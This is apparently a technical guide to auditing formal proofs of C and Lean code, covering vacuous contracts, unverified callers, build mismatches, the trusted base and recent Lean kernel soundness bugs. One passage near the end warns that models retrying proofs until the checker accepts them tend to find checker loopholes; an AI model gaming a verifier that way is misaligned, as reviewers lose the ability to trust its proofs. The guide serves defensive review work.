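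A contract that no input can meet makes everything provable. Suppose one engineer requires whole blocks of 32 weights, and another later adds a limit of 16 to get rid of a failed obligation about a small scratch array:

```c
/*@ requires whole_blocks: n >= 1 && n % 32 == 0;
    requires fits_scratch: n <= 16;
    ensures  \false; */
void unpack_row(float *y, int n)
{
    y[n + 1000] = 0.0f;
}
```

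The contract gives no size for `y`, and the postcondition `\false` can never hold. WP can still prove both the write and the postcondition. The obligation for the write covers every n that is at least 1, a multiple of 32 and at most 16. No such n exists, so the obligation is true. WP prints 100%, with no sign of the mistake.

With `-wp-smoke-tests`, WP reports a failed smoke test here because the solvers can prove a false statement from the precondition. The option also adds smoke tests further into a function, for example after a call, where a stub with a contradictory postcondition would make everything after the call provable.

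Smoke tests can miss a contradiction that is hard to find, and the students' two axioms about a tensor's element count might well get through. A small caller with ordinary values is a better test:

```c
void witness(void) { float y[32]; unpack_row(y, 32); }
```

WP cannot prove `fits_scratch` at this call, so the reviewer also learns which clause to question. If WP proves every clause, at least one input satisfies the contract.

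### Do real callers meet the precondition?

A contract can be satisfiable and still exclude every input that matters, as `requires n <= 0` does for a matrix routine. To catch this, the reviewer lists every call to each verified function and marks whether WP proved the precondition there, the program checks it at run time, or someone assumed it. Such a contract shows up as an unproved precondition only if the proof included the calling function.

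Data from files needs the closest look. This caller checks that a tensor lies within the file before it loads it, and all three numbers are 64-bit and unsigned:

```c
if (offset + size > file_len) return -1;
load_tensor(file + offset, size);
```

A malicious file can contain an offset of 2⁶⁴ − 8 and a size of 16. The sum wraps around to 8, the check passes, and the pointer ends up 8 bytes before the start of the file's data. If `load_tensor` requires `size` readable bytes, WP can't prove that the call meets this requirement. The correct test is `size > file_len || offset > file_len - size`, which can't wrap around.

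A stub can also hide an assumption that the input is well-formed. If the contract of the function that reads the header guarantees at most four dimensions, the proof covers only well-formed files. The reviewer can delete that guarantee and run WP again. Any proof that now fails depended on it.

lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean, had an unverified caller of this kind. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from 2026, describes how the program's archive parser took a size from the file and requested that much data without comparing it with the file's length. A 156-byte archive that claimed several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The proofs covered compression and decompression, and *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* notes that the archive parser had no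 theorems at all.

### What does the proof take for granted?

Every stub, axiom and unproved lemma is an assumption. In C files, the reviewer can search for functions that have a contract but no body, and for the ACSL keywords `axiom` and `admit`, which state facts without proof. Frama-C's Report plug-in, which Correnson and colleagues describe, consolidates the status of all properties and can export the list as a table. The list matters for the LeNet-5 proof, for example, because all of its operators are stubs.

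Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates the command on a false proof. Lean's logical definition of a low-level string function disagreed with the compiled version. For a one-byte slice at an enormous position, the definition gave the empty string and the compiled code gave the whole original string. Lean could therefore prove that a certain slice was empty with its ordinary evaluator, and that the same slice contained text with its native evaluator, which runs compiled code. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

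Native evaluation adds an axiom that the compiled code is right, so the checker was not at fault. `#print axioms` listed this axiom along with Lean's three standard ones. A reviewer who sees it should ask the prover to redo that step without native evaluation, or add Lean's compiler to the list of trusted programs.

### Which checks did the tool generate?

The command line is the main evidence of which checks a proof covers, because it shows whether `-wp-rte` and the unsigned and downcast options were on. The goal names also help, because RTE labels its assertions by kind. If a file full of size calculations has no goal with `unsigned_overflow` or `unsigned_downcast` in its name, the options were probably off.

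A reviewer can test the options and the contract together by planting a fault, such as deleting the second guard from a copy of `nbytes`, and running the same command. If the options are on, the assertion before the cast fails. If they are off, the postcondition still fails because the function can again return a size that is too small. If the postcondition is missing too, WP proves everything, so the original proof did not depend on that guard. For a proof of llama.cpp's GGUF parser, the obvious fault to plant is the overflow that the first security fix missed.

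### Is this the program that ships?

To find out whether the verifier and the release build use the same version of a function, the reviewer can put an `#error` line, which stops compilation, into the version meant for release:

```c
#if defined(__AVX2__)
#error "reviewer: reached the AVX2 version"
```

If the release build stops here and Frama-C does not, the proof is about other code.

Macros that check conditions need the same care. Many programs define something like this:

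```c
#ifdef NDEBUG
#define CHECK(c) ((void)0)
#else
#define CHECK(c) do { if (!(c)) abort(); } while (0)
#endif
```

After `CHECK(n <= cap)`, WP can rely on n ≤ cap, because the program would otherwise have stopped. CMake's standard release settings define `NDEBUG`, which removes the check. The proof remains valid for the debug build, but users run the release build, in which n can exceed cap.

Compiler flags can also undo a repair that the proof relies on. The corrected clamp for quantisation uses the test `!(x > -128.0f)`, which is true when x is NaN. GCC's `-ffast-math` option lets the compiler assume that NaN never occurs, so it may replace the test with `x <= -128.0f`, which is false for NaN. The NaN then reaches the integer conversion again. Frama-C doesn't model this option. The reviewer should compare the flags and target integer sizes used for the proof with those used for the build,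 and record the exact commit.

The reviewer still has to account for code outside the verified files. On Linux, `nm -u` lists the functions that a compiled file uses but does not define, and each should be either verified or listed as an assumption. If the program starts threads, a WP result covers at most one thread's work. Frama-C does not process CUDA files, and for GPU proofs the reviewer also has to read the preconditions, which a language model may have written.

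### The trusted base, layer by layer

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to hold for the running program. The top layer is the specification, which a person has to read whichever tool they use. The bottom layer is the hardware, where a flipped bit in an address register can send an access that was proved safe to the wrong address. The table lists the layers in between and what must be correct in each under four approaches.

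| Layer | WP on C code | VST with CompCert | A program written in Lean | Anthropic's proofs of compiled code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the program | Frama-C's parser and WP's memory model | A formal definition of C | Lean's definitions | A model of the RISC-V processor |
| Producing the statement to prove | WP and its simplifier | Nothing further, since Rocq checks the program logic | Nothing further | The program that builds the theorem |
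| Checking the proof | Why3 and the solvers | Rocq's kernel | Lean's kernel | Rocq's kernel |
| Compiler | All of it | The parts outside CompCert's proof | Lean's compiler and a C compiler | Nothing |
| Runtime and operating system | C library and operating system | C library and operating system | Lean's runtime as well | Agreement with the model of Linux |

A bug in the simplifier, Why3 or a solver could make WP accept a false obligation. Proof assistants avoid most of this risk because their kernel checks every step, regardless of how the proof was found.

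Evidence on how often solvers wrongly accept false claims is limited but reassuring. *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* describes a random search and an exhaustive search of small cases for such errors in Alive2, a tool that uses the solver Z3 to check compiler optimisations. The searches found very little, although the post's author suspected that less-tested features might still hide bugs. A reviewer can reduce the risk for WP by running the proofs once with each solver alone, since a wrong answer would then have to occur twice. That doesn't test Qed, which settles many obligations before they reach a solver.

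Combining tools adds a risk, because they may model C differently. For example, an engineer might use the Frama-C plug-in Eva for a function full of casts and another plug-in, WP, for its callers. Correnson and colleagues warned in 2024 that combining plug-ins that model C differently was still "a work in progress". They advised restricting the code and annotations to constructs that every plug-in involved understands. This advice is likely to matter for the casts in quantised kernels.

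lean-zip shows what can happen in the runtime layer. The blog post's author, who had no part in writing lean-zip, removed the theorems and documentation so that an AI agent would not know the code was verified, and had the agent fuzz it. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times. They found no memory fault in the verified code, but they did find one in `lean_alloc_sarray`, the C++ function with which Lean's runtime allocates arrays of bytes.

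The function adds a 24-byte header to the requested length n. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime allocates 23 bytes and then reads the file's data into them. A crafted 156-byte archive was enough to trigger the overflow, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. The tensor-size functions have the same error. No theorem about lean-zip could have ruled it out, because the theorems are about Lean's mathematical arrays, which have no header and no 64-bit limit.

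The post compares this with a 2011 study that tested C compilers with random programs. The study found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes but did find some in its unverified front end.

### When the checker is wrong

de Moura (2026), in *Why Lean?*, written by Lean's chief architect, argues that users need to trust only a small kernel, and that several independent kernels exist. In the summer of 2026 this claim had a hard test. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no visible gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, the statement from which everything follows. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after his report.

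*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains the cause. When a data type contains itself inside another type, the kernel builds an auxiliary type to handle the nesting. Parameters that no field mentions were missing from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked them. An invalid term passed as such a parameter could then lead to a proof of False. Lean's normal front end catches such a term, so an attacker has to write a program that sends the declaration straight to the kernel.

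The recommended defence against dishonest proofs is a tool called comparator, but Lean (2026) warned that the bug could be used against it too. An independent kernel written in Rust, nanoda, did make the check that the official kernel omitted. However, a week-old version of nanoda still accepted the Collatz file, which also exploited an unrelated bug in that version. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a third checker, written and partly verified in Lean. That work had already exposed an earlier soundness bug, but its checker shared the official kernel's fault because its code for such types was ported from that kernel.

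In the same weeks, Patrick Hulin found another soundness bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean fixed it on 22 July. Lean's August release notes list fixes for several more bugs. One of these, like the Collatz bug, affected users of comparator.

An honest person is very unlikely to trigger these bugs by accident. The risk is greater when a model writes the proof and keeps trying until the checker accepts it. De Moura's slides quote the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that reinforcement learning is very good at finding such loopholes. A reviewer of a model-written Lean proof should therefore recheck it with current versions of two kernels that share no code. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected, so older proofs need rechecking too.

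### The sceptics and the replies

According to Inc. Russia, Will Wilson, who runs Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, points out that a proof does not protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. He also says that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and that its own tests then found more faults in the code. The article doesn't say whether these faults violated the proved property, which would count against the verification tools, or came from unproved code or unstated requirements, which would show that the proof covered too little.

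In lean-zip, where the details are public, both faults were outside the proofs. Testing is still worthwhile after a proof, and is most useful on the parsers, stubs and runtime that the proof leaves out. But 105 million runs without a memory fault in the verified code are only partly evidence for the theorems. The main published theorem states that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, so it doesn't cover malformed files. The lack of memory faults is probably due in large part to the Lean language, which doesn't allow ordinary code to index past the end of an array.

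Wilson's company, Antithesis, doesn't treat testing and proof as rivals. It published a post by Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods, in which he describes them as different trade-offs and rejects the idea that proof is the top rung of a ladder that starts with unit tests (Antithesis, 2026).

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the company Proofcraft, warn that developers may feel falsely secure if AI writes the specifications too, Inc. Russia reports. Two papers offer some support for this. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* examines formal models that beginners wrote with AI in the language TLA+, and judges the results poor. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* disputes the assumption that formal work can't be sloppy. The danger is greatest when the same AI model writes the code and the specification, because one misunderstanding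 can end up in both. For example, the printed ReLU kernel from ProofWright has the same misplaced bracket in its code and its postcondition.

A wrong specification is less of a worry for memory safety than for functional correctness, because RTE generates the safety assertions from the code and no author can misstate them. An author can still get the preconditions, stubs and options wrong, and the audit examines these.

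Engineers can also test a specification. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) describes grading specifications against traces, which are records of what a running system did. *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (Antithesis, 2026) addresses the same problem for two production libraries that keep several servers in agreement. For a tensor library, an engineer could record the arguments of every kernel call while loading a hundred real models, then check each call against the kernel's precondition. If a contract requires n to be a multiple of 32 and the record contains n = 40, either the contract is too narrow or the program has a bug.

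To test a postcondition, the engineer does the opposite, supplying wrong results and checking that the contract rejects them. The contract of the guarded `nbytes` accepts a result of 0 for a 4-byte tensor, so it fails this test until someone adds the missing clause.

A good specification can also detect bugs that tests miss. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* presents bugs from real Python projects in the SWE-Bench benchmark. For each one, a formal specification distinguishes the faulty code from the later fix, though both versions pass the project's own tests.

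### Stating the result

A short statement can carry the outcome of the audit. For the guarded `nbytes` and its caller `clear_last`, it might look like this once the reviewer has confirmed each line:

```
Proved:       nbytes returns the exact size or 0; neither function
              triggers a run-time error that RTE checks for
Code:         nbytes.c at commit <hash>, two functions
Inputs:       element size, extents and strides from 1 to 65,535
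Callers:      clear_last proved; file parser not verified
Assumed:      contract of get_block; no axioms
Checks on:    memory access, signed and unsigned overflow, downcasts
Build:        64-bit x86, same macros and flags as the release
Tools:        Frama-C 33.0 with WP; Alt-Ergo and Z3 run separately
Audit:        smoke tests passed; witness call proved;
              two planted faults, both detected
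Not covered:  compiler, C library, body of get_block, threads, GPU code
```

The form has no line for the number of obligations proved, because that number depends mainly on which checks someone switched on.
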